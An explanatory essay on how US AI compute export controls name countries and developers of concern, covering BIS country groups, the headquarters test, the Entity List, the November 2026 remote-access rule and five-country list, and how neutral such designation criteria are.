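# Neutral criteria for naming countries and developers of concern under AI compute controls

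## How AI compute controls name countries and companies

Export controls on AI compute are government rules that restrict who may obtain compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. A company can get compute by owning chips or by renting capacity in a data centre. The controls apply only to some buyers, so the officials who write them need a way to name the countries and companies they cover. A designation is an official decision to place a country, company or facility in a more tightly restricted category. A designated country or territory is called a jurisdiction of concern, and a designated company or laboratory that builds AI systems is called a developer of concern.

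Officials can name a country or company because it meets a criterion that any other might also meet, or they can choose the name first and find a criterion afterwards. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how the rules work. The examples here come mostly from the United States, where the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers most of the controls on AI chips.

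### Why governments control chips

An AI system is the product of data, algorithms and compute. Compute depends on chips, which are physical objects, while data, algorithms and finished models are files that people can copy and share at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why chips are a good point of control. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A seller can refuse to ship a chip. Officials can measure computing power in standard units. And a handful of firms dominate the key steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

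The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a seller can no longer refuse a buyer once the chip has shipped. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls assume governments can check who uses a chip after the sale, detect shipments that pass through third countries, and stop restricted parties from renting equivalent computing power online. The controls don't provide any of these abilities. Much of the complexity in the US rules comes from trying to make up for this with paperwork about who owns the buyer and who its customers are.

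### Licences, and goods made abroad

An export licence is government permission for a particular shipment or transfer. The exporter first finds the item on the Commerce Control List, which BIS's *Part 738* divides into ten categories, each with the same five groups. Advanced AI chips carry the code 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics. The exporter then works out whether the code, destination, recipient and intended use together require a licence. If they do, BIS reviews the application under a stated policy. A presumption of denial means BIS will refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise, a presumption of approval means BIS will approve unless it has a reason to refuse, and case-by-case review starts with no presumption.

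Most advanced AI chips are made in Asia, but the foreign direct product rule can still bring them under US export law. It covers certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia without passing through the United States can therefore need a US licence. The requirement applies to the manufacturer as well as the chip's designer. When BIS listed two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, foundries abroad needed a licence before sending them the chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

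### One order, four ways of being named

Suppose a data-centre operator in Malaysia orders 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. US rules could catch the order in four ways.

The plainest method is to name countries by destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered Country Groups. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR*, exporters use these groups mainly to check whether a licence exception is available, and only secondarily to identify countries of concern. (The EAR are the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers.) Group D lists the countries of concern to the US government, with a column for each type of concern. In BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, D:1 stands for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. Since October 2023 the chip controls have covered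 countries in any of these three columns, except those also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of favoured partners. Israel, for instance, is in D:4 but is excepted because it is also in A:6.

None of these columns was drawn up with AI in mind. BIS copies D:5 from the State Department's list of arms embargoes, and where the two differ, the State Department's version prevails. The group has 22 members, according to a TechCrunch count cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). They include Haiti and the Central African Republic as well as China and Russia. Malaysia is in none of the D columns, so until November 2026, when BIS named it and four other countries separately, the columns were no obstacle to an order from a Malaysian company for use in Malaysia.

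The answer changes if the Malaysian operator is a subsidiary of a Chinese firm. The chip rules also consider where the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters. If that is in Macau or a D:5 country, the order needs a licence wherever the buyer is located, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, discussed whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without the required licences.

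BIS can also name individual buyers on the Entity List, a public list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. To list a party, BIS needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the party has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This is the only one of the four routes that requires a finding about a particular company. Companies can get around a listing by setting up affiliates under other names. BIS tried to extend the list automatically to firms at least 50 per cent owned by certain listed parties, but its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the extension until 9 November 2026.

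The last route is by end use. A Malaysian-owned operator might appear on no list and plan to keep every chip in Malaysia, but rent most of the machines to a customer in Beijing. This was a major gap in the controls before November 2026. Companies from restricted countries could use the chips by renting capacity abroad, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that an operator who later uses installed chips to serve such customers must also get authorisation at that point.

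### Measuring the compute

BIS measures "a set amount of compute" in total processing performance (TPP), which scores a single chip as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because each operation combines a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is processing. An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, and 2 × 495 × 16 is roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs about twice as fast, but the bit length halves, so the score stays the same. TPP doesn't measure memory, so the H200, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, has the same score.

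The November 2026 rule adds up chip scores across a data centre and sets the threshold at 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 760 chips at 15,800 TPP each. That agrees with the figure of about 750 H100s or H200s that The Vanguard USA takes from TechCrunch. The Malaysian order of 1,000 chips comes to 15.8 million TPP. If the operator rents 700 of the chips to its Beijing customer, it provides about 11.1 million TPP and stays under the threshold; at 800, it provides about 12.6 million and the supplier needs a licence. Splitting the 800 chips between two sites that pool their resources does not avoid the licence requirement, because the rule counts linked data centres together. Because the threshold is fixed in TPP, it will allow fewer chips as chips get faster.

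### How the rules got here

The routes did not arrive together, and one large scheme came and went without ever taking hold:

- October 2022: BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. US companies have typically needed a licence to sell such chips there ever since, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).
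- October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the chip controls to the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries and added the headquarters test. It set a presumption of denial for Macau, the D:5 countries and companies headquartered there, and a presumption of approval for everyone else who needed a licence.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the whole world into tiers.
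- May 2025: the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule.
- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips of the H200 class for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS restricted remote access, named five more countries and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

Between May 2025 and November 2026, even specialists found it hard to say what the law was. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it was unclear which parts of the abandoned rule still held. Two accounts of the law just before the November rule, published four days apart, differ. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries to which chip exports already needed a licence, while A&O Shearman describes controls aimed in general at China,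 Macau and companies headquartered there. BIS maintains that the headquarters test applied throughout, but it did not issue guidance saying so until 31 May 2026.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

Someone who calls a designation neutral may mean that the government stated the criterion before it had a particular case to decide, that officials apply it equally, so that two companies with the same relevant facts get the same answer, that outsiders can check the result, or that nobody decided beforehand who should be on the list. A rule can pass some of these tests and fail others, and a good deal of argument about fairness in export controls arises because people use "neutral" in different senses.

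The headquarters test does well on the first three. BIS published it, and the list of D:5 countries is public. On its face, it treats a Chinese parent the same as a Haitian one. Anyone with decent corporate records can find where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered. But the test fails the fourth. BIS wrote in 2023 that its revisions aimed to restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military, and The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the ban on selling the most advanced chips to China as an effort to keep the US edge in the two countries' AI rivalry.

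A rule can be neutral in the first three senses without being neutral in the fourth, because the first three concern its form and how officials apply it, while the fourth concerns its purpose. A bank's lending criteria openly serve the bank's interest in being repaid, but the bank can still publish them, apply them evenly and let an auditor check the files. An applicant who is refused a loan that a neighbour got on the same facts has a real complaint. An export control serves one state's security in much the same way.

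Security does make the first three harder to meet, though, most clearly in the case of advance notice. Companies asked BIS for longer delays before new controls took effect, and BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. This is a good argument against announcing the date of a restriction long beforehand, but a weaker one against publishing the criterion, which can stand for years before anyone meets it. Publishing the criterion still has a drawback, because an operator who knows that the threshold is 12 million TPP can stay under it by renting out only 700 chips.

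Equal application depends on which differences between countries count as relevant. The exemption for A:5 and A:6 countries counts friendship with the United States, which is defensible if friendly governments guard the chips better but is otherwise favouritism. On whether outsiders can check the rules, one commenter told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand the October 2022 rule, and that other firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful trade to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. Findings about a named company are harder to check than an address or a chip count, because the facts behind them may come from intelligence that the government will not release.

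A criterion can be neutral in the fourth sense about some countries. If the stated purpose of a control is to hold back China, no criterion will be neutral about China, but that purpose does not in itself single out Malaysia or Brazil. BIS restricts chips to those two countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, which means the goods may end up with a user or country not authorised to have them. That is a factual claim, and in principle the same kind of facts could put any other country on the list or take these two off it.

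## The five countries named in November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires, among other things, a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The five-country list and the rule's control on remote access are both meant to stop Chinese companies from getting compute through third countries, but the list depends mainly on where the chips are going, while the remote-access control depends on who a data centre's customers are.

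### The worldwide control on remote access

A risk that the remote-access control already prevents is not a reason to name a country, so any judgement of the list depends partly on what the control covers. Its threshold of 12 million TPP is fairly low. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this equals five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each holding 72 chips, and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a single customer more than twice as much each year without a licence. BIS reviews applications above the threshold case by case. Operators who were already serving companies from Macau or the D:5 countries on a large scale have 90 days to get a licence.

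The control extends past a data centre's direct customers. A&O Shearman explains that a supplier also needs a licence if, for example, the data centre's customer is an Indonesian firm that will use the compute to train models for a Chinese company. To show that it didn't know of such a use, the supplier must collect the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS exempts compute that serves only commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't count as recommender systems.

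Lawyers doubt whether BIS has the power to do all this. It used to advise companies that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS also urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule always covered some rentals, including those in which a company from Macau or a D:5 country uses more than half of a data centre's compute. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable". The five-country list rests on the ordinary power to license shipments, so it would probably survive a court decision against the control on renting, which gives the government one reason to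 want both.

### "Higher-than-normal" and "unacceptable"

In the rule's summary, BIS describes the five as countries "which present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A few pages later it calls them destinations "for which there is an unacceptable risk of diversion". These are different tests, though A&O Shearman fairly reports both phrases by joining them with "and/or".

To apply "higher than normal", an official needs a baseline, which could be what is normal for all countries or for those that import many chips, and a way to measure each country against it. To apply "unacceptable", the official instead needs a decision about how much diversion the United States will tolerate, which depends on how much damage a diverted chip does and how much harm comes from restricting honest trade.

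Suppose, with invented figures, that the normal loss is 1 chip in 1,000. A country that loses 3 in 1,000 is above normal, but if it imports 2,000 chips, it loses only six, which BIS might reasonably accept. A country with a normal loss rate that imports 800,000 chips loses 800. If those are H100s, they total about 12.7 million TPP, more than the amount that triggers the remote-access control. The first test would catch the small importer and miss the large one, and the second might well do the reverse.

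The rule's summary and list of changes give no baseline, no tolerable level of risk and no figures for any of the five countries. The second passage introduces their names with the words "which for the purposes of this IFR are" (IFR means interim final rule). Read literally, this makes a country's risk unacceptable because BIS has listed it. Neither A&O Shearman nor Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) reports a definition or any country-by-country evidence. A&O Shearman does note a similar gap elsewhere, since BIS left "significant volume" undefined in the provision on existing data-centre arrangements. BIS may well have evidence about the five in its licensing records or intelligence files, but an official in Brasília can't tell from these two passages why Brazil meets the test and a neighbouring country doesn't.

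In the same sentence that names the five countries, BIS says the Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs (the national security adviser), but it gives no matching procedure for removing a country. Commerce can therefore add a country without consulting the State Department, whose diplomats will have to explain the decision, and it doesn't need either official's consent. BIS can always amend its own regulations, and governments and companies can formally ask it to do so during the comment period. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry comment on the remote-access threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. A comment asking BIS to publish the baseline behind "higher-than-normal" would be at least as useful.

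Commerce may not have chosen the five countries. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes that wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

### What the listing means for a buyer

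A company in one of the five countries now needs a licence for advanced chips and for the servers that contain them. The requirement covers transfers within each country as well as imports, so a Thai company may need a licence to sell its servers to another Thai company. Steptoe reports that BIS reviews applications case by case. It considers whether the transaction is contrary to US national security or foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement.

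The last two factors describe the applicant's government, so a Malaysian operator with exemplary records cannot change them, and a careless operator benefits if its government scores well. They are also the closest the rule comes to publishing criteria for countries, although BIS presents them as grounds for deciding applications, not for drawing up the list. If BIS also used them for listing, a government would at least know what to improve.

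Even if BIS eventually approves most applications, the wait can delay projects and their financing. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, expects "delays of months" for new projects. He told CNA that lenders hold back when a borrower can't say when the chips will arrive (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*).

Recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from the requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one build data centres side by side in Johor, only the Malaysian company has to apply to get its chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that this exemption doesn't override other export controls, so the American company's supplier still needs a licence if the site will rent more than 12 million TPP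 to Chinese customers.

The exclusion is reasonable on security grounds, because an American parent has assets and executives within easy reach of US prosecutors, and BIS can punish it directly if chips go missing. But that reasoning depends on the company, which fits poorly with a list that attributes the risk to the country. A Japanese or German company with a spotless record has to apply for a licence in Malaysia just as a local start-up does. Hendrichs also expects the change to affect firms that rent from a US cloud provider less than telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips. People who suspect that the rule also serves American cloud companies will cite this difference, whatever the drafters intended.

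The rule also contains a threat that applies to every country. Commerce says it will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips, or a lower status for the country in the US export control system. It may also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions could hurt manufacturers and farmers who have no part in the chip trade.

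The word "tolerate" introduces a test of a government's conduct, which is different from the risk of diversion. A country with a busy port and hundreds of electronics resellers may have a high risk of diversion even if its police pursue every case they find. Yet one of the threatened consequences is a licence requirement for chips, similar to the one the five already face. If BIS adds a sixth country, other governments will need to know whether the reason was the country's geography or its government's complicity.

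### How other countries fare

The five countries were never in the columns of Country Group D that trigger the chip controls. For buyers without an American parent company, though, BIS's stated policy is often stricter toward the five than toward the countries in those columns.

| Destination | When an exporter needs a licence | Starting point for review |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Always, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or US ultimate parent and the exporter reports monthly | Case by case |
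| D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5, A:5 and A:6 | Always | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Always, unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities | Presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman |
| Macau and D:5 countries, including China | Always | Presumption of denial, but case by case for some less powerful chips going to China and Macau |

Steptoe's summary is ambiguous about the Emirates, but both firms report a presumption of approval for the D:1 and D:4 countries. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) listed the countries covered by the chip controls that BIS extended in October 2023. Those outside D:5 included Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Vietnam. Unless their status has changed since, a Pakistani company that applies for advanced chips has a presumption of approval and a Singaporean company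 doesn't. American companies, by contrast, can equip a site in Malaysia without a licence but need one in Vietnam, because BIS attached the US exclusion only to the five-country requirement.

Oddly, BIS's stated policy is to review an order for H200s case by case whether it comes from a telecoms company in Singapore or a company in Shanghai. BIS introduced this policy for China in January 2026. It covers H200-class chips below 21,000 TPP with a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided that the exporter supplies certain information. For faster chips such as Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000 TPP, BIS presumes denial for China but still reviews orders from Singapore case by case.

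None of this shows how BIS will decide. Under "case by case" review, it could approve nearly every Singaporean applicant and refuse most Chinese ones. The lenient treatment of places like Kyrgyzstan can also be defended on the grounds that a generous presumption does little harm if few advanced chips go there. But that defence relies on the volume of chips, so it fits the word "unacceptable" much better than "higher-than-normal".

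### How the governments responded

Singapore's digital development and trade ministries responded within a day, saying in a joint statement on 17 November that they were studying the measure, as AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported that morning. Later that day Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate US checks on companies in Singapore. He said that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but acts against businesses that use the country to get around them. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, met Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary in charge of BIS, and the two sides agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to US technology.

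Wong also disputed what the sales figures imply. According to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia, Both Pledge Compliance*, Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its global chip revenue to Singapore, while only 1 per cent of the chips are used there, based on 2025 statistics. Wong said most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. Whether the 1 per cent is a share of Nvidia's worldwide sales or of the chips billed in Singapore, roughly 95 per cent or more of what Nvidia bills there ends up elsewhere.

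The gap between the two figures is not evidence of diversion, since a multinational may run its purchasing through a Singapore office and install the chips in Texas. Judging risk by billing would overstate the number of chips within reach of smugglers in Singapore by a factor of about 20 or more. But shipments are harder for investigators to follow when the invoice goes to one country and the chips to another, and a dishonest trader can exploit that. The licence requirement depends on where chips are sent, so it mostly concerns the smaller figure. Wong said that his main concern was the chips used by local companies and data centres, that the government tracks them, and that Singapore could manage some loss of transshipment business.

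Both sides can cite Singapore's record on enforcement. In February 2025 its police and customs opened an investigation into several companies, including the Singapore-based cloud firm Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in server purchases. Singapore let US officials inspect Megaspeed's site in June 2025, but the inspection didn't settle the matter. By November 2026 Megaspeed was at the centre of a scandal over allegations that it had funnelled Nvidia chips to China, although the company told reporters that its business was "legitimate and lawful".

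Malaysia has more investment at stake, as its data-centre industry has attracted nearly US$100 billion since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply, though he told Reuters he was unclear how the rules would affect the financing of individual firms. Malaysia had already begun to tighten its own oversight. Days before BIS released the rule, according to The Vanguard USA, Johari said that data centres would have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processors, the type of chip used for most AI work.

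Indonesia's Government Communications Agency told CNA (*US AI chip export curbs*) that the government was reviewing the measure, consulting industry and open to "technical dialogue" with its counterparts. M Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at the Centre for Strategic and International Studies in Jakarta, wants the government to examine how many AI chips Indonesia imports, which sectors use them and which data centres run them. Indonesia could use those records to contest its designation, or could find that the US concerns had some basis.

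### The case for the list, and the question of Brazil

The case for naming the four Southeast Asian countries is fairly strong. Hendrichs says that most of the reported cases in the past two years of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies passed through the region. The import figures also look suspicious. According to The National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, well beyond what the size of their economies would suggest, as US controls on China tightened and Chinese demand moved to data centres nearby. A government that waited for proof in each country would act only after the chips had gone. Naming the four together also makes it harder for a smuggler shut out of Johor to move across the strait to Singapore.

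Each piece of evidence has a weakness, however. If the four countries received, say, 70 per cent of all the advanced chips sold outside the United States and China, about 70 per cent of the diversion cases would pass through them even if each had a normal rate of diversion. Investigators also find more cases where they look harder. The National Law Review points out that a Chinese company had little reason to smuggle chips when it could apparently rent them legally in Malaysia. Much of the region's import boom may therefore have come from remote access, which BIS now restricts worldwide through the other half of the rule. The remaining reason for the list is the physical movement of chips, for which there is less public evidence. That evidence still seems enough to justify closer checks in the region, but it doesn't show that all four countries belong in the same category.

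The regional argument doesn't support naming Brazil, because Hendrichs was talking about Southeast Asia and the import boom took place in countries close to China. To justify Brazil's inclusion, BIS could start by counting how many advanced chips exporters have shipped there, and how many of those inspectors can find in Brazilian data centres or trace to a lawful buyer. Some missing chips will have broken down or been badly recorded, so the figure would mean little until BIS did the same count in countries it left off the list.

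BIS's own licensing and enforcement work could supply more evidence. In May 2025 BIS gave companies a list of red flags in transactions and buyers' behaviour, based on diversion schemes it had identified. If Brazilian orders raise those flags more often than orders from comparable countries, that would support the phrase "higher-than-normal". So would confirmed chip shipments from Brazil to China, failed inspections, or a record of the Brazilian authorities refusing requests for help. BIS could publish these totals without exposing an informant. Evidence that Chinese companies rent compute in Brazil would not be enough, because the remote-access control already covers that. A diplomatic quarrel would not be enough either, because it has nothing to do with where chips end up.

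BIS might instead be trying to prevent future smuggling through Brazil. If the rule makes smuggling through Southeast Asia harder, traders will look for other routes, and a large economy with growing demand for data centres is a plausible one. Acting early would then make sense, but the same prediction applies to other large economies outside the region, so BIS would have to explain why it began with Brazil.

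## Deciding what a designation is for and whom it names

Whether Brazil belongs on a list depends on the list's purpose. Missing chips would be good evidence for listing it as a place where chips are diverted, but poor evidence for listing it as a hostile military power. Officials therefore need to decide the purpose before they write a criterion. They also need to decide whether they are naming a country, a company, a building or a pattern of behaviour, because each requires different evidence.

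### Four purposes and the lists they produce

A government might restrict someone's access to compute to keep it from a hostile military, to stop diversion, to restrain unsafe AI development, or to enforce an international agreement.

The US chip rules have had a military purpose from the start. BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that China seeks advanced chips to help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. A list for this purpose would start with armed forces, then add the laboratories and companies that supply them. It would include China and Russia but not Singapore. Including civilian users is harder to justify. A hospital group in Shanghai makes no weapons, so officials who name the whole country have to argue that the Chinese army could obtain the hospital group's chips.

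A diversion list names routes, so it makes sense only alongside a list of destinations. In *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus Under the Export Administration* (2022), BIS extended to Belarus industry controls that had applied only to Russia, because it was concerned that the goods would pass through Belarus to Russia. If the United States dropped those controls on Russia, that reason for controlling Belarus would disappear. Malaysia's place on the five-country list depends on the China controls in the same way.

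A list meant to restrain unsafe AI development would name developers for what they train and how carefully they do it. It would probably start with American companies, since they include many of the leading developers. US export controls can't restrain these companies at home, because a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas is not an export. BIS also cites military threats, weapons proliferation and foreign policy as the concerns of its governing statute, and a reckless training run doesn't clearly fall under any of them.

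Finally, an agreement gives its members grounds to name anyone who breaks its terms. A state that never signed has not broken them, so if the members refuse to sell it chips, they should state that their criterion is non-membership.

A Chinese military university, a Singaporean reseller that uses false invoices and a Californian laboratory with weak safeguards could each deserve a place on one of these lists. If a government put all three on a single list, each could fairly complain that it had nothing in common with the other two. The reseller isn't part of a military, and the university may have excellent safeguards. The government would have a reason for each entry, but an outsider could not work out one rule from the names.

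Compute controls use Country Group D:5, a list made for arms embargoes. In February 2026 BIS removed Cambodia from the group because the United States had lifted its arms embargo on the country the previous October. The headquarters test uses D:5, so it no longer covers companies headquartered in Cambodia. The remote-access control that BIS introduced in November also uses D:5 and doesn't treat those companies as restricted customers either. Because the decision was about arms sales, BIS would have made the same change even if Cambodian companies had been passing compute to China.

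The remedy is to give each entry a purpose and keep to it. The November 2026 rule partly does this, because BIS cites diversion as the reason for the five-country list and the training of advanced models as the reason for the remote-access control. BIS applies the remote-access control according to where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, so a careful Chinese laboratory faces the same restriction as a careless one. The control is therefore not a safety measure, although its stated reason makes it easy to mistake for one.

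### Who counts as rogue or non-compliant

People who propose new regimes can define their targets from scratch. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that the major powers deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They also want states to cooperate in keeping AI chips from "rogue actors", whom they define as "terrorist groups and small pariah states".

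Most governments already keep lists of terrorist groups, although they disagree about some of the names. "Small pariah states" is much harder to apply. The phrase gives no measure of size, and whether a state is a pariah depends on which other states shun it, so Washington and Beijing would draw up different lists. North Korea would be on many lists, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite its theft of billions through hacking and cryptocurrency as an example of what rogue states do. But if theft is the reason for naming a state, the criterion could be "a government that steals through cyberattacks", which would also apply to large and popular states.

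The word "small" excludes China from the category. Hendrycks and colleagues would deter superpowers by influencing their intentions, and would limit the capabilities of rogue actors because such actors are less predictable. Yet their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China. They may have meant only to show how inspectors would catch a breach of the existing US rules. A Chinese official asked to join a common effort against terrorists would still want to know whether the same inspectors would also look for chips bound for China.

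Their deterrence scheme has an even looser test. A state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its AI project poses an unacceptable risk. They suggest inspections to help states tell destabilising projects from ordinary consumer services, but the rival still decides what counts as destabilising.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, judge developers by their conduct instead. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a global system that would halt AI training above an agreed amount of computation. They point out that inspectors need a clear rule before they can identify non-compliance, and they report that regulatory proposals often use thresholds such as 10²⁵ operations for a training run. A developer that exceeded the limit would be in breach whether it was in Beijing or San Francisco.

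The proposal limits computation rather than relying on tests of dangerous capabilities, because such tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Capability tests would be used only to adjust the limit. Experts could lower it when a model reached a given level of performance with less computation than earlier models had needed. A developer could then become non-compliant without increasing the size of its training runs, so an agreement would need to date each limit and say how it applies to runs already under way.

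When a training run exceeds a compute ceiling, it is easier to establish that the developer is non-compliant than that the state is, because the government might have ordered the run, ignored it, or failed to find it. If a government finds such a run, stops it and reports it, it has done what the other members should want. Designating it anyway would give the next government a reason not to report.

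The US remote-access threshold and a global ceiling of 10²⁵ operations would restrict different developers. A data centre at 12 million TPP can perform 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Running at full speed, it would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 154 days. At 40 per cent of full speed, which is more realistic, it would take nearly 13 months. A Chinese company could therefore rent capacity just under the US threshold and exceed the global ceiling in little more than a year. An American company with a larger cluster could exceed the ceiling in weeks without being subject to the remote-access control.

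### Country, headquarters, company, facility or conduct

Each unit that a government can name has its own errors and its own cost.

| What the government names | Whom it restricts wrongly | Whom it misses | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Honest buyers who happen to be there | Subsidiaries of restricted companies elsewhere | The delivery address, and later whether the chips are still there |
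| Headquarters or ultimate parent | Foreign subsidiaries that pose no risk | Front companies with no visible link to the real buyer | Corporate records, often in several countries |
| Company | A company that officials have misjudged | Affiliates and successors under other names | A public list, once officials have investigated |
| Facility or address | Unrelated tenants | Companies that move, and remote users | The address, and sometimes the site itself |
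| Conduct by anyone | Honest newcomers whose orders look odd | Smugglers who look ordinary | Each customer's behaviour over time |

The country is the easiest unit to check and the crudest. Adding the headquarters test helps with subsidiaries, but BIS reported persistent efforts to evade its chip controls through intermediaries and shell companies. If a Malaysian businessman with no formal tie to China sets up a company to order chips and resell them to a buyer in Shenzhen, the company passes the test because its ultimate parent is Malaysian. A company can also move its headquarters to Singapore without moving its engineers.

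Naming companies lets a government act in a friendly country without casting suspicion on the whole country. BIS's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) added 40 entities and four addresses. Turkey, a NATO ally, had 14 of the entries, one more than Russia. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* lists reasons for the additions that include shipping US goods on to Russia and misleading officials during checks on imports. These accusations concern particular businesses, so a Turkish company that had done nothing of the kind kept its access.

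The four addresses are listed because companies can easily change their names. The people behind a dozen shell companies may keep using one office, and an exporter can check a delivery address against a list in seconds. But an honest company renting a room in the same building may then have trouble getting supplies. For compute, the most useful facility to name is the data centre, because the chips should stay there. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare declared inventories with what they find, use tamper-evident cameras between visits, and look for undeclared sites in satellite images. These measures would not identify a customer who logs in from another country.

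Designations based on conduct depend least on nationality. The trade publication WorldECR (2025) reports that BIS's guidance on diversion contains eleven behavioural red flags. They include customers who began ordering advanced chips only after the controls started in October 2022, orders of commercial quantities to a residential address, and companies with hardly any online presence. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so many honest companies also placed their first orders after the controls started. The timing of a first order is therefore a good reason to question a customer, but not to designate one.

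Conduct is easier to observe when the customer rents compute instead of buying chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) note that once a chip has left the country, the government can't recall it or control its use. A provider of rented compute knows how much each customer is using, because it bills by the chip-hour, and it can cut the customer off at any time. Egan and Heim propose that providers verify customers above a compute threshold, keep records, and report customers that match "high-risk" profiles to the US government. The scheme could support both export controls and domestic safety rules.

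Customer checks don't remove the need for a criterion, because the government would still have to write the "high-risk" profiles. A customer could also stay below the threshold by splitting its computing among several providers, which is why Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate. Companies that own their chips have no outside provider to watch them, though the scheme could require them to keep similar records.

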